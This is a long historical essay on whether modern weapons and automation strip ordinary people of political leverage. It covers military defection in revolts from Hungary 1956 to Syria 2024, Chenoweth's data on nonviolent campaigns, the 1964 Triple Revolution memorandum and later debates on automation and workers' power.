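### Weapons and the soldiers who use them

The English writer Katharine Chorley published *Armies and the Art of Revolution* in 1943. According to The Spectator's *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), her main thesis was that the actions of the armed forces generally decide whether a revolution succeeds. She argued that rebels cannot beat a professional army that uses all its weapons, so they win only if something else, such as defeat abroad or a mutiny, cripples the army first. In her view, modern weapons made an army unbeatable as long as it obeyed orders, but did not guarantee that it would obey them.

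The novelist Aldous Huxley (1947) wrote in *Science, Liberty and Peace* that the tank, the flame-thrower and the bomber had "made nonsense of the old techniques of popular revolt". He therefore recommended Gandhi's method of unarmed disobedience, because better weapons would not help a government that people refused to obey. He admitted that it might fail against a completely ruthless ruler, but thought people would be no worse off than if they had submitted, or fought and lost. He suggested that the Germans, then under foreign occupation, might be the first Western people to try it on a large scale.

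In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought modern arms had made popular revolts impossible unless a considerable part of the armed forces joined in. A dictator could keep soldiers from joining by giving them a better life than workers, which became easier the worse workers lived. In his view, a government that also controlled the food supply would have absolute power for as long as the army and police stayed loyal. He expected governments to eventually learn to indoctrinate children so well that, after a generation, they would need neither soldiers nor police.

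Russell still expected such dictatorships to lose in the end, because they would persecute their scientists and fall behind in weapons. He predicted that after fifteen years of peace, Soviet military technology would be clearly worse than the West's. The prediction did not come true on time. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and had as many long-range nuclear missiles as the United States by about 1970, although it lagged badly in computers by the 1980s.

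### The party and its ideology

Hannah Arendt, a German-born philosopher who had fled the Nazis, wrote much less about technology in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She argued that Hitler and Stalin had broken up every independent group until people were too isolated to act together, and had then used terror even against their own supporters. She thought they were working towards "a system in which men are superfluous". She did describe the secret police's dream of a giant wall map showing who knew whom and how well. She thought such a map would be difficult but not impossible to make, and AI surveillance now brings it much closer.

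In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features of a totalitarian state: an official ideology, a single party, a police force that used terror, control of the economy, and near-monopolies of mass communication and of weapons. They attributed the two near-monopolies to modern technology. A private citizen could own a musket or a printing press, but not a tank division or a broadcasting network. Friedrich and Brzezinski thought a revolution against such a state was improbable.

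In "Dictatorships and Double Standards" (1979), Jeane Kirkpatrick, who later became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, compared traditional autocracies with communist governments and hardly mentioned technology. She argued that traditional autocrats left families, religion and customs mostly alone, so their countries might one day become democratic. Communist governments tried to control the whole of society, and none had ever become a democracy. She was right that none had, but she saw no reason to expect that to change.

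### Hungary, 1956

A revolt in Hungary tested Friedrich and Brzezinski's model in the year they published it. On 23 October 1956, secret police fired on demonstrators outside the radio building in Budapest. The government called out the army, but many soldiers stood aside or gave the crowd their rifles. Colonel Pál Maléter took tanks to fight rebels at a Budapest barracks, changed sides, and became minister of defence. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) used Hungary as her example of how weapons can change hands "within a few hours" once soldiers stop obeying.

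Within a week the government had accepted most of the rebels' demands. On 4 November the Soviet army attacked with more than a thousand tanks. The fighting killed about 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers. Even after some eight years of communist rule, with its schools, informers and radio monopoly, the Hungarian government could not count on its own army, whereas the Soviet government could rely on soldiers who were foreigners in Budapest.

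Soviet troops had also put down a rising in East Germany in 1953, and they led the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Czechoslovak army had orders not to fight, and civilians argued with the tank crews and took down street signs to confuse them. The Soviet leaders had hoped to install a friendly government at once but could not find enough Czechs and Slovaks to form one. It took them eight months to remove Alexander Dubček, the reforming party leader.

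### Iran, 1979

The shah of Iran had a feared secret police and an army of about 400,000 men, one of the best equipped in the world. His soldiers obeyed at first, and in September 1978 they killed dozens of demonstrators in a Tehran square. But the protests continued, and strikes by oil workers cut off much of the government's income. The shah controlled broadcasting, so the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini spread his sermons on cassette tapes, which his supporters copied and passed around.

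Over the winter, conscripts deserted in growing numbers. In February 1979, air force technicians mutinied and handed out weapons. The generals then declared the army neutral, and the government fell the same day. The United States, the shah's main ally, did not send troops to save him.

Russell had expected pay and privileges to keep soldiers loyal, and the shah treated his officers very well. But many of the ordinary soldiers were conscripts who went home to the same families as the demonstrators. The German socialist Karl Liebknecht had described this problem in 1907, writing that modern militarism "arms the people against the people itself" (quoted in *Arms and the People*).

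The shah's fall counts against the claim that modern weapons alone had made governments safe. It doesn't refute Kirkpatrick, because Iran was one of her traditional autocracies. The revolution led to another dictatorship, which was more careful than the shah's. Khomeini's government distrusted the old army and created the Revolutionary Guards, a separate force chosen for loyalty, which later helped it put down several waves of protest.

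### Poland, 1980 to 1989

Poland's government lost even though its armed forces obeyed it. Solidarity, a trade union that grew out of shipyard strikes in 1980, soon had about ten million members in a country of 36 million. In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law. Soldiers and police arrested thousands of people and broke the strikes, and riot police shot nine miners dead at one coal mine. Historians still argue about whether the Soviet Union would have invaded if he had not acted.

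On Chorley's theory, that should have ended the revolt, but Solidarity survived underground, and the government could not repair the economy without the cooperation of workers who hated the regime. After new strikes in 1988, Jaruzelski's ministers agreed to talks and then to a partly free election. In June 1989 Solidarity won all but one of the seats it was allowed to contest, and by September Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, allowed the change of government. He could have used soldiers to stop it, as the Soviet Union had in Hungary, but soldiers could not have made the workers run Poland's factories properly.

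### East Germany, China and Moscow

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting. Local officials asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer, and let the march go ahead. Nobody knows whether the men would have fired, because nobody gave the order. The several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers stationed in East Germany stayed in their barracks, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

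Huxley had correctly guessed who would revolt and how, more than forty years early. Russell's forecast about education proved inaccurate. Most of the younger marchers had been schooled entirely under communism, yet the East German government still needed about 90,000 full-time secret police and perhaps 180,000 informers to watch 16 million people. It also never had a real monopoly on communication, because most East Germans could watch West German television.

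The Chinese government had crushed a revolt four months earlier. When unarmed troops tried to enter Beijing in May 1989, crowds blocked their way. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into the city and went to prison for it. The leaders then brought in units from many parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, the units shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people. Burma's army had killed more demonstrators the year before, and it also stayed united. Neither government depended on foreign troops, so Gorbachev's restraint could not bring either one down.

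The leaders of the Moscow coup of August 1991 included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB, the security service. They formally commanded millions of men, but to take the Russian parliament they needed a few hundred from the KGB's elite Alpha unit, whose officers refused to attack. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

The claim that modern weapons had made revolt hopeless and Kirkpatrick's expectation that communist states would stay as they were both proved wrong. The totalitarian model explained somewhat better how long these governments could last without popular consent, since the Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years. Chorley's narrower claim about obedient armies fits most of the cases. Outside force explains much of the rest. Several Eastern European governments had relied on Soviet tanks since the 1950s and collapsed within months of losing them.

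### Whether anyone can predict what soldiers will do

The political scientist Zoltan Barany has developed Chorley's argument. According to *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, a revolution needs the army's support, or at least its neutrality, to succeed. In *Armies and Revolutions*, Barany (2013) argues that someone who knows enough about an army, its state and its society can make a good guess about how the army will respond. His later book, *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why*, looks at how united the army is, how the government has treated it, and who is in the crowd.

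Tunisia's security forces abandoned the president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, in January 2011. An American official quoted by the radio station KGOU (2016) said that even Ben Ali had not seen it coming. About five years after the event, Barany said that it was predictable "if you were asking the right questions". That may be true, but a list of forecasts made beforehand would be better evidence.

### Arendt on robot soldiers

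By 1969, Arendt put much more weight on the people who carry out a ruler's orders. In *Reflections on Violence*, which she expanded into the book *On Violence* (1970), she noted that theorists had been saying since 1900 that better weapons made revolution less likely, yet the century had been full of revolutions. She thought the gap between the state's weapons and the people's had always been so large that widening it made hardly any difference. In her view, governments always win a contest of violence against violence as long as soldiers and police are willing to use their weapons.

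Arendt's argument depends on distinguishing power from violence. She used "power" to mean something that comes from people acting together, so it always needs numbers. Violence depends on tools, and good tools let a few people use it against many, but those few still have to cooperate. A master controlled slaves who outnumbered him because other masters stood by him. A totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. When students and strikers shook France in May 1968, President de Gaulle went to see his generals and won their support by making concessions. Arendt wrote that he would not have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

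She concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone, and that only robot soldiers could change this, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. Earlier in the essay she listed, among things "we know", that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than fifty years later, governments still employ millions of soldiers.

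Arendt thought unarmed resistance could fail. If Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler, she wrote, the result would have been "massacre and submission". But she also thought terror eventually destroys the cooperation a government needs, and that Stalin's successors relaxed it because they saw it would paralyse the country. She admired the Danes, who refused to help the Nazis deport Denmark's Jews in 1943. Bernstein, in *Violence*, recounts how they warned the Jews and took them to Sweden in fishing boats. That case suggests she was too pessimistic about resisting Hitler, although it helped that neutral Sweden was only a few miles away.

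Her argument, like Hume's, proves only that a ruler needs some people, not that he needs most of them. In 1989, China's leaders needed only enough soldiers from outside Beijing, not the support of the city's people.

Robot armies might also need people. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz admits that someone has to build, program and maintain drones, but thinks a programmer or an electrician can justify that job much more easily than a soldier can justify shooting dissenters. This seems right, because soldiers and police can see the people they are told to shoot. Serbian police ignored an order to fire on crowds in 2000, and Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* reports that some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. A technician in a distant workshop would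 see nobody. Even so, a robot army would not have solved Jaruzelski's problem, because he needed Poles to work as well as to stay off the streets.

### How often revolts succeed

The cases above are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often revolts succeed. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has tried to count all revolts, and *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) lists 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Of these, 303 were armed and 325 relied mainly on *civil resistance*, meaning unarmed mass action such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations. Chenoweth counts a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak and because of its own efforts. The results for the whole period cover only the 565 campaigns that had ended.

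| Result | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65 percent in the 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that modern states became immune to revolt around 1950. Chenoweth attributes the campaigns' success mainly to their size. Unarmed movements attract more people, and more kinds of people, so they are more likely to cause *defection*, in which soldiers, police or officials refuse to carry out orders.

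People may also choose peaceful methods when they already expect to win, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. Chenoweth finds that nonviolent campaigns still do better after allowing for the type of government, its military strength and how much repression it uses. That answers part of the objection, but no dataset can measure everything organizers knew about their chances. The one-year rule also has an odd effect on India's independence movement, which, according to Harvard Magazine, counts as only a partial success because the British took too long to leave.

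### Why revolts have failed more often since 2010

People began 96 nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019, far more than in any earlier decade, but a smaller share succeeded. In the 2020 article, Chenoweth mostly blames the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent after 2010. Organizers relied too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to call on social media, and too little on general strikes, which do more damage but need long preparation. More than half of the movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and violence gives governments an excuse to crack down.

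Chenoweth is less convinced by the view that governments have become stronger. Observers tend to call a regime unshakeable until it falls and weak afterwards. Sudan's Omar al-Bashir held power for thirty years and looked secure until protests led his generals to remove him in 2019. Chenoweth also doubts that America's declining interest in promoting democracy explains much, since the United States had often supported dictators.

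But weak movements cannot be the whole explanation, because armed rebels rarely organize through Facebook and their success rate fell by an even larger proportion. Part of that fall happened because the superpowers armed fewer rebels after the Cold War. Still, when very different kinds of revolt fail more often at the same time, it is reasonable to suspect that governments have become better at resisting them.

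Chenoweth has given more weight to governments in other interviews. In one with Michelle Nicholasen, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth blamed "smart repression", in which police use the internet to pick out organizers instead of attacking whole crowds. In 2011 Sudanese security agents allegedly invented a protest on Facebook, and about 17,000 people said they would come. The agents arrested some of those who came, tortured some of them for their passwords, and used the accounts to find others.

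In 2025 Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that defections, especially by security forces, had become less common. Governments had learned from cases like Serbia. They purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, train soldiers and police not to sympathize with crowds, and bring in foreign troops for the worst jobs. Saudi troops went to Bahrain in 2011, and Russian troops to Kazakhstan in 2022.

Bahrain is good evidence for this view. Chenoweth had found that governments almost always gave way once 3.5 percent of the population joined a protest at its peak. Bahrain's protesters passed that level and lost anyway. The country's Sunni monarchy had recruited many of its police from Sunni communities abroad, and most of the protesters were Shia, so few policemen were likely to have relatives among them.

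Most recently, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, the Nonviolent Action Lab, estimates that about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy have failed since 2010. This isn't directly comparable with the 34 percent success rate in the 2020 article, which covers campaigns to remove a government or win independence. Such campaigns can succeed without bringing democracy. Egyptians, for example, forced out Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but a general seized power two years later.

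Soldiers still defect. In August 2024, Bangladesh's army would not enforce a curfew against huge crowds, and Sheikh Hasina, prime minister for fifteen years, fled the country. Rulers who guard against this can create other risks. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping, Part II* describes research by Theodore McLauchlin, who found that armies in regimes well protected against coups can still fall apart, with some soldiers starting a civil war. Syria's regime was well protected against coups, but soldiers who deserted in 2011 formed some of the first rebel units, and Bashar al-Assad survived largely because Iran and Russia fought for him. When the rebels attacked again in November 2024, his allies did little to help, his soldiers mostly would not fight, and he lost power in under two weeks.

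## The 1960s: the automation scare and the Triple Revolution memorandum

In the 1960s, several American writers predicted that computers would soon replace people in running factories. They wrote mostly about unemployment, but some also asked what political power people would have once nobody needed to employ them.

### What alarmed people

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who had worked on automatic aiming for anti-aircraft guns, gave the best-known early warning. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he wrote that machines had already lowered the value of human muscle, and that computers would lower the value of the human brain, at least for simple decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators would still find work, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". A year later he warned Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, that factories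 without workers would cause disastrous unemployment.

By 1960 Wiener was also worried about control. Donald Michael's *Cybernation* (1962), a pamphlet for a Californian think tank, quotes an article in which Wiener described a program that could beat its own programmer at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener argued that even if people could stop such a machine, they might not understand it well enough to see in time that they should.

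Michael coined *cybernation* for production by computers joined to self-regulating machines. Some of his examples were impressive. The Census Bureau needed 50 statisticians in 1960 for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950. Automatic lifts had replaced 40,000 operators in New York, and the chemical industry had raised its output by 27 percent since 1956 with 3 percent fewer production workers. Other machines were less revolutionary than they sounded. The modern use of "automation" comes from a department Ford set up in 1947, and the history website Bunk points out that the department's plans relied mostly on nineteenth-century technology for speeding up the production line.

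The machines arrived when jobs were scarce. Unemployment was about 3 percent when the Korean War ended in 1953, but it averaged at least 5.5 percent in every year from 1958 to 1963, reaching 6.8 percent in 1958 and 6.7 percent in 1961. In July 1963 senators from both parties proposed a commission on automation. Their resolution called the plight of displaced workers "a major problem facing the Nation" (U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964). *Confronting Automation*, by the historian Andrew McGee, describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public. *Cybernation*, a response to Michael's pamphlet published in Dissent, predicted that people would very soon be asking whether industrial workers would have any hours of work at all.

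### Michael on government by computer

Michael thought cybernation might endanger democracy even if everybody had enough to live on. Governments would need computers to handle problems that involved masses of data. He expected only governments to have both the data and the money for the largest systems, so officials would know things that nobody else could check.

Michael then imagined an opposition with the same data, its own computers and access to the government's programs. He thought this would not help much, because most people still could not tell which side's program was better. Public opinion would matter only among the few who could follow such arguments and a few others who cared about policy but knew little about computers. He also suspected that many of the analysts had little patience with the slow and illogical ways of democracy.

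In "Cybernation: The Silent Conquest" (1962), Donald Michael expected that within about twenty years there would be "a small, almost separate, society of people in rapport with the advanced computers". Most other people would work short hours at public jobs that the government had deliberately not automated. They would spend their free time on private amusements, lose interest in politics and accept rule by an elite.

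Michael also saw why workers might not be able to prevent this. Automation would shrink the industrial unions, which could soon lose "the leverage they now have". Employers would mostly stop hiring rather than fire people, so the damage would be hard to see at first. By the time the government noticed a crisis, the unions might be too weak to make it act.

He was wrong about who would have computers. By the early 1980s small firms and students could buy them. In 1974 Congress also created the Congressional Budget Office so that it would have its own analysts and not have to rely on the president's, which was close to what he had imagined for the opposition.

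Most voters still cannot check the economic models that governments use, but they can often judge the results. According to a computerized American survey of South Vietnam's villages, about two-thirds of the population lived in secure areas at the end of 1967. A few weeks later, communist forces attacked most of the country's main cities. Americans did not need to understand the survey to conclude that the war was going badly, and President Johnson soon announced that he would not seek re-election. Michael's prediction of a separate computer elite that governs everyone else did not come true within the twenty years his forecast covered.

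### Boggs and Willhelm on Black workers

James Boggs, a Black car worker in Detroit, argued in *The American Revolution* (1963) that American industry had already begun to make some people unnecessary (reprinted in Boggs 2011, *Pages from a Black Radical's Notebook*). Farmers who lost their work to tractors in the 1920s could move to the cities and join the assembly lines, he argued, but workers who lost those jobs to automation had nowhere to go. Boggs noted that mules had posed no such problem, because farmers could stop breeding them.

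Marxists had assumed that industry would always need a mass of workers, who would one day use their numbers to take power. Boggs thought they had never faced the possibility that capitalism could do without those workers. Employers would then have to feed people instead of living off their labour, and most of the cost would fall on taxpayers who still had jobs. He expected a bitter conflict between those who wanted to support the unemployed and those who would let them starve. e-flux's *Introduction to Boggs* says the book was both a cause and a result of a split in his socialist group.

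Three years later Boggs was more hopeful about politics. In *The Negro and Cybernation* (Boggs 1966), he argued that Black Americans had always taken the jobs, houses and schools that white people had left behind. Cybernation was now removing the jobs at the bottom, so the old route into industry had closed. But Black Americans were moving into teaching, social work and the civil service. He expected officials in these fields to make the important decisions about how to distribute what the machines produced. He also argued that employers had less control over people they did not employ, who "can choose to exercise their political powers".

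The sociologist Sidney Willhelm drew the opposite conclusion in *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970). The Los Angeles Times (1995) quotes his argument that automation moved Black Americans from a "state of oppression into one of uselessness". Employers who exploit people need to keep them alive and working, but Willhelm feared that white Americans would feel no such need once machines did the work. He was still worried in 1986, when he published the article "The Economic Demise of Blacks in America: A Prelude to Genocide?"

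### The memorandum of March 1964

On 22 March 1964, 26 people sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution 1964). Boggs signed it, as did Michael Harrington, whose book had helped make American poverty a political issue. The other signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, the publisher of *Scientific American*, a retired general, and the student-left leaders Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin.

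The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons and the worldwide demand for human rights, but most of the memorandum was about cybernation. "The Triple Revolution" argued that because most Americans got their income from a job, those replaced by machines could buy only the bare minimum, so firms would sell less and lay off more workers. The country could then have idle factories, unemployment and poverty at once, even though it could produce enough for everyone. The signers thought only military and space spending, about a tenth of national output, kept unemployment from being several times higher.

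They offered several kinds of evidence.

- Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than its historical average.
- Official figures showed about four million people out of work, but the signers thought more than eight million wanted jobs, because many had given up looking.
- About 15 percent of all teenagers in the labour force were unemployed, and about 30 percent of Black teenagers.
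- The economy had added 4.3 million jobs between 1957 and 1962, but private industry had created only about 200,000 of them "through its own efforts".

The signers accepted automation and proposed that the government guarantee every person and family an adequate income, whether or not they worked. For the transition, they wanted to train an extra 100,000 teachers a year, build as many as a million low-cost homes a year, and spend at least $2 billion a year on public works. They also wanted unions to organize the unemployed, and public planning agencies to manage the transition under democratic control. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald dissented from the transition proposals because they expected machines to take most of the new conventional jobs too.

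Howard Scott's Technocracy movement had also wanted to separate income from work, but it would have abolished elections. "The Triple Revolution" argued that people freed from dull jobs would have time to become better citizens. It did not explain why a government would pay a decent income to people whose work it no longer needed. In a covering letter printed with the memorandum, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution warned of "unprecedented economic and social disorder" if nobody acted. The threat of disorder gives a government a reason to keep the unemployed quiet, but not necessarily to give them a say in politics. A White House lawyer thanked the committee and promised to consider its ideas.

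### Replies from the left and from economists

Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the memorandum's economics but called its faith in democratic planning naive. It argued that the planners would serve the capitalist class, and that a small group that owned the machines might decide whether the "unwanted humanity" would survive. A cleverer ruling class, it suggested, might pay everyone an income, but only to keep them docile until genetics offered a way to breed people who could not rebel. Of the forecasts made during the automation scare, this one came closest to saying that ordinary people would become completely dispensable. *Beyond Automation* gave no timetable and little evidence, but it did ask why rulers would be generous.

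Other critics doubted the economics. Paul Mattick (1962), a Marxist writer, pointed out in a discussion of Michael's pamphlet that machines had long been displacing workers while the workforce kept growing. The president's economic advisers thought more investment and consumer spending would help most. Ben Seligman, a union economist who had signed the memorandum, complained in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, that the advisers admitted only grudgingly how far technology was distorting the economy.

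A commission that Congress created in August 1964 gave the fullest reply. Its fourteen members included Reuther, Thomas Watson of IBM, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. The New York Review of Books said the commission's job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two members were economists.

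In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress separated two questions that the memorandum had run together. Technology had a large effect on which workers lost their jobs. The total number out of work depended mainly on how much people, firms and governments were spending. The commission explained this with a simple sum:

output growth needed to keep unemployment steady = growth of the labour force + growth of output per hour − fall in average hours worked

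If the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, output per hour grows by 3 percent, and average hours fall by half a percent, output must grow by about 3.5 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. If it grows more slowly, unemployment rises even without any unusual advance in technology.

Output grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953, but by only 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960. The labour force was growing faster than before, so unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 percent a year and unemployment fell. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", provided that the government kept total spending high enough.

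It also found no sudden break in productivity. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 percent a year in the 35 years up to 1945, and by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947. Without farming, the second figure was only 2.5 percent, so much of the acceleration had happened on farms rather than in the computerized factories that worried people. The signers' figure of 3.5 percent covered just three years after a recession, when firms can usually raise output quickly without hiring many people.

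The commission was less complacent than its best-known sentence suggests. It recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find work elsewhere. Reuther, Young and three other members still thought the report lacked urgency.

### What happened to jobs

The blogger Conversable Economist (2014) notes that unemployment was about 5 percent when Johnson signed the law creating the commission, and 3.8 percent when it reported. The memorandum had said that raising demand was getting harder every year. It estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to reduce it to an acceptable level. Output grew by more than $150 billion over the next three years, although some of that was inflation.

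| Year | Unemployment | People employed | Manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 5.5% | 66 million | 15 million |
| 1964 | 5.2% | 69 million | 16 million |
| 1970 | 4.9% | 79 million | 18 million |
| 1979 | 5.8% | 99 million | 19 million |
| 2000 | 4.0% | 137 million | 17 million |
| 2019 | 3.7% | 158 million | 13 million |

The signers' one partial excuse is the Vietnam War, because they had said that military spending was helping to prop up the economy. Johnson cut taxes in 1964, as his economists wanted, but he also sent half a million soldiers to Vietnam. However, the armed forces shrank by about 1.4 million people between 1968 and 1975, and the number of jobs in the country kept growing.

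If machines had been replacing people faster and faster, output per hour should have risen faster too. Instead, its growth slowed from almost 3 percent a year in the 1960s to well under 2 percent a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, while computers were spreading through offices. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

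The prediction that the economy would soon need far fewer workers did not come true. Michael had also expected computers to do original thinking as well as most middle-level staff by the early 1980s, but that took about forty years longer. The share of American women working or looking for work rose from 38 percent in 1960 to 60 percent in 2000, although he had expected women to face growing barriers to employment as routine office jobs disappeared.

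### Why work did not run out

Economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have since explained more precisely how automation can destroy many jobs without reducing the total. They treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Making a car might involve 100 equally important tasks, of which machines do 40 and people do 60. In the simplest version of their model, workers receive 60 percent of the income from making cars.

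If machines take over another ten tasks, the workers' share falls to 50 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But automation also makes cars cheaper, so people buy more of them or have money left for other things, which raises demand for workers in the tasks people still do. Firms also invent new tasks, such as programming the machines. If ten new tasks done by people replace ten that machines used to do, the workers' share returns to 60 percent.

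In their notation, tasks run from *N* − 1 to *N* and machines do all of those up to *I*, so the workers' share of income is:

workers' share = *N* − *I*

Automation raises *I* and new tasks raise *N*. The total demand for labour depends on this share and on how much the economy produces.

Michael expected machines that recognized fingerprints to replace bank tellers. Cash machines did take over much of the tellers' work from the 1970s, and a typical branch then needed fewer of them. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of tellers rose slightly for decades. It fell sharply only after about 2010, when customers began to bank on their phones. According to the economist James Bessen, lift operator was the only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 census that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation.

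Some of the memorandum's own evidence fits this account. "The Triple Revolution" treated it as a bad sign that most new jobs since 1957 were in the public sector, mainly in teaching. But a richer country with more children could afford more teachers, and machines could not do their work. Something similar happened later in nursing and care for the elderly.

The model does not guarantee that new tasks will keep pace with displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced the demand for American labour by about 0.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks raised it by almost exactly as much. Over the next thirty years, displacement rose to about 0.7 percent a year, while the gain from new tasks fell to about 0.35 percent. They infer these figures from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers, so the estimates may also reflect other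 causes, such as weaker unions. The account also assumes that people remain better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new tasks, and general-purpose AI might make that assumption false.

### Who lost work, and how much power they lost

The forecasters were right that the losses would fall heavily on particular people and places. By the commission's figures, American coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and the mining region of Appalachia stayed poor for decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and found that employment and wages fell most where industries had installed the most robots, including around Detroit.

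The memorandum's complaint about official unemployment figures also holds up rather well for men. The unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work, so it can be low even when there are many people whom employers don't want. About 3 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 were neither working nor looking for work in 1964, compared with about 11 percent in 2019. Automation was only one cause of the increase, along with imports, disability and prison.

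Boggs and Willhelm were right that Black workers were especially exposed. The economist William Lazonick and his colleagues describe how six million Black Americans left the South between 1916 and 1970, as large industrial companies were becoming major employers of manual workers. Many therefore reached the northern factories shortly before they began to close or automate. The Black unemployment rate has usually been about twice the white rate ever since. Even so, the poverty rate among Black Americans fell from about 55 percent in 1959 to about 32 percent in 1969.

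The cotton fields of the South offer the best test of whether these people also lost political power. Machines picked about half of the American cotton crop in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. Landowners who no longer needed pickers had little to lose by punishing them for political activity. In 1962 a Mississippi landowner evicted Fannie Lou Hamer, who had worked on his plantation for eighteen years, because she tried to register to vote. Planters and politicians later blamed the region's hardship on the market, but the History News Network points out that political decisions also contributed.

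Yet Black southerners gained more political rights in those years than at any time since the 1860s. In Mississippi, fewer than 7 percent of Black adults could vote in 1964 and about 60 percent could by 1967. Their own protests did much to bring this about, as did the votes of Black people who had moved north, where both parties wanted their support in close elections. Planters no longer needed Black southerners' labour, but national politicians needed Black votes or feared more disorder. This counts against the idea that people lose all their leverage when employers stop needing them. But Black northerners' votes gave them leverage only because the United States already had competitive elections.

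Boggs's hope that the unemployed would turn to politics partly came true. In 1973 Detroit elected its first Black mayor, Coleman Young, who had once worked in a Ford factory. But many employers and taxpayers had already left the city, so Young had much less money to spend than earlier mayors.

Willhelm's worst fear did not come true, but the later growth in incarceration resembles it. The number of people in American prisons and jails rose from under 400,000 in 1970 to about 2.3 million in 2008, and a large share of them were Black men with little education and poor job prospects. Rising crime and longer sentences explain much of this increase, so it is weak evidence that the country was locking up workers it no longer needed.

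The signers' main proposal was a guaranteed income. In 1969 President Nixon, a Republican, proposed a narrower version, a minimum income for poor families with children. The House passed his plan in 1970, but it failed in the Senate. In 1975 Congress instead created a tax credit for poor families, but only if somebody in the family had a job.

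## 1964 to today: the working class in post-industrial politics

Workers can keep their jobs and still lose political power. They may lose interest in opposing anyone, or their jobs may change so that a strike does little harm. Automation did not put most people out of work in the 1960s, but between 1964 and 1980 five writers, most of them socialists, argued that the industrial working class was losing power in something like these ways.

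### Marcuse on contented workers

Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher in the United States, thought that comfort and fear of communism had reconciled workers to the society they once threatened. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) traced this partly to changes in the factory. Machines had made work less painful, though often more monotonous. Skilled workers were losing their independence on the job, and with it "the power to stop a process" that harmed them. Workers also had no clear target for their anger, because owners had become officials in large organizations.

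At a Caltex oil refinery in France, union delegates studied the company's accounts as carefully as shareholders would, and the unions agreed to postpone wage claims when the company needed to invest. The managers were less pleased when the delegates began to question contracts and costs.

Marcuse's claim was mostly about what workers wanted, and there was much evidence against it over the next fifteen years. In May and June 1968, at least seven million French workers went on strike, more than ever before. Italy had a wave of strikes in 1969, and British miners helped bring down a government in 1974. Strikes became rare after 1980, but unemployment and a series of defeats explain that better than contentment does.

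### Touraine and Bell on knowledge

The French sociologist Alain Touraine taught at Nanterre, where the student revolt of 1968 began. The New York Review of Books quotes his view that the new ruling class owed its position to "knowledge and a certain level of education" rather than property. He noticed that the most radical people in 1968 had been technicians, researchers and students, not railwaymen, dockers and miners. He still thought that no strong movement could do without workers, because they were the largest group under the new class's control.

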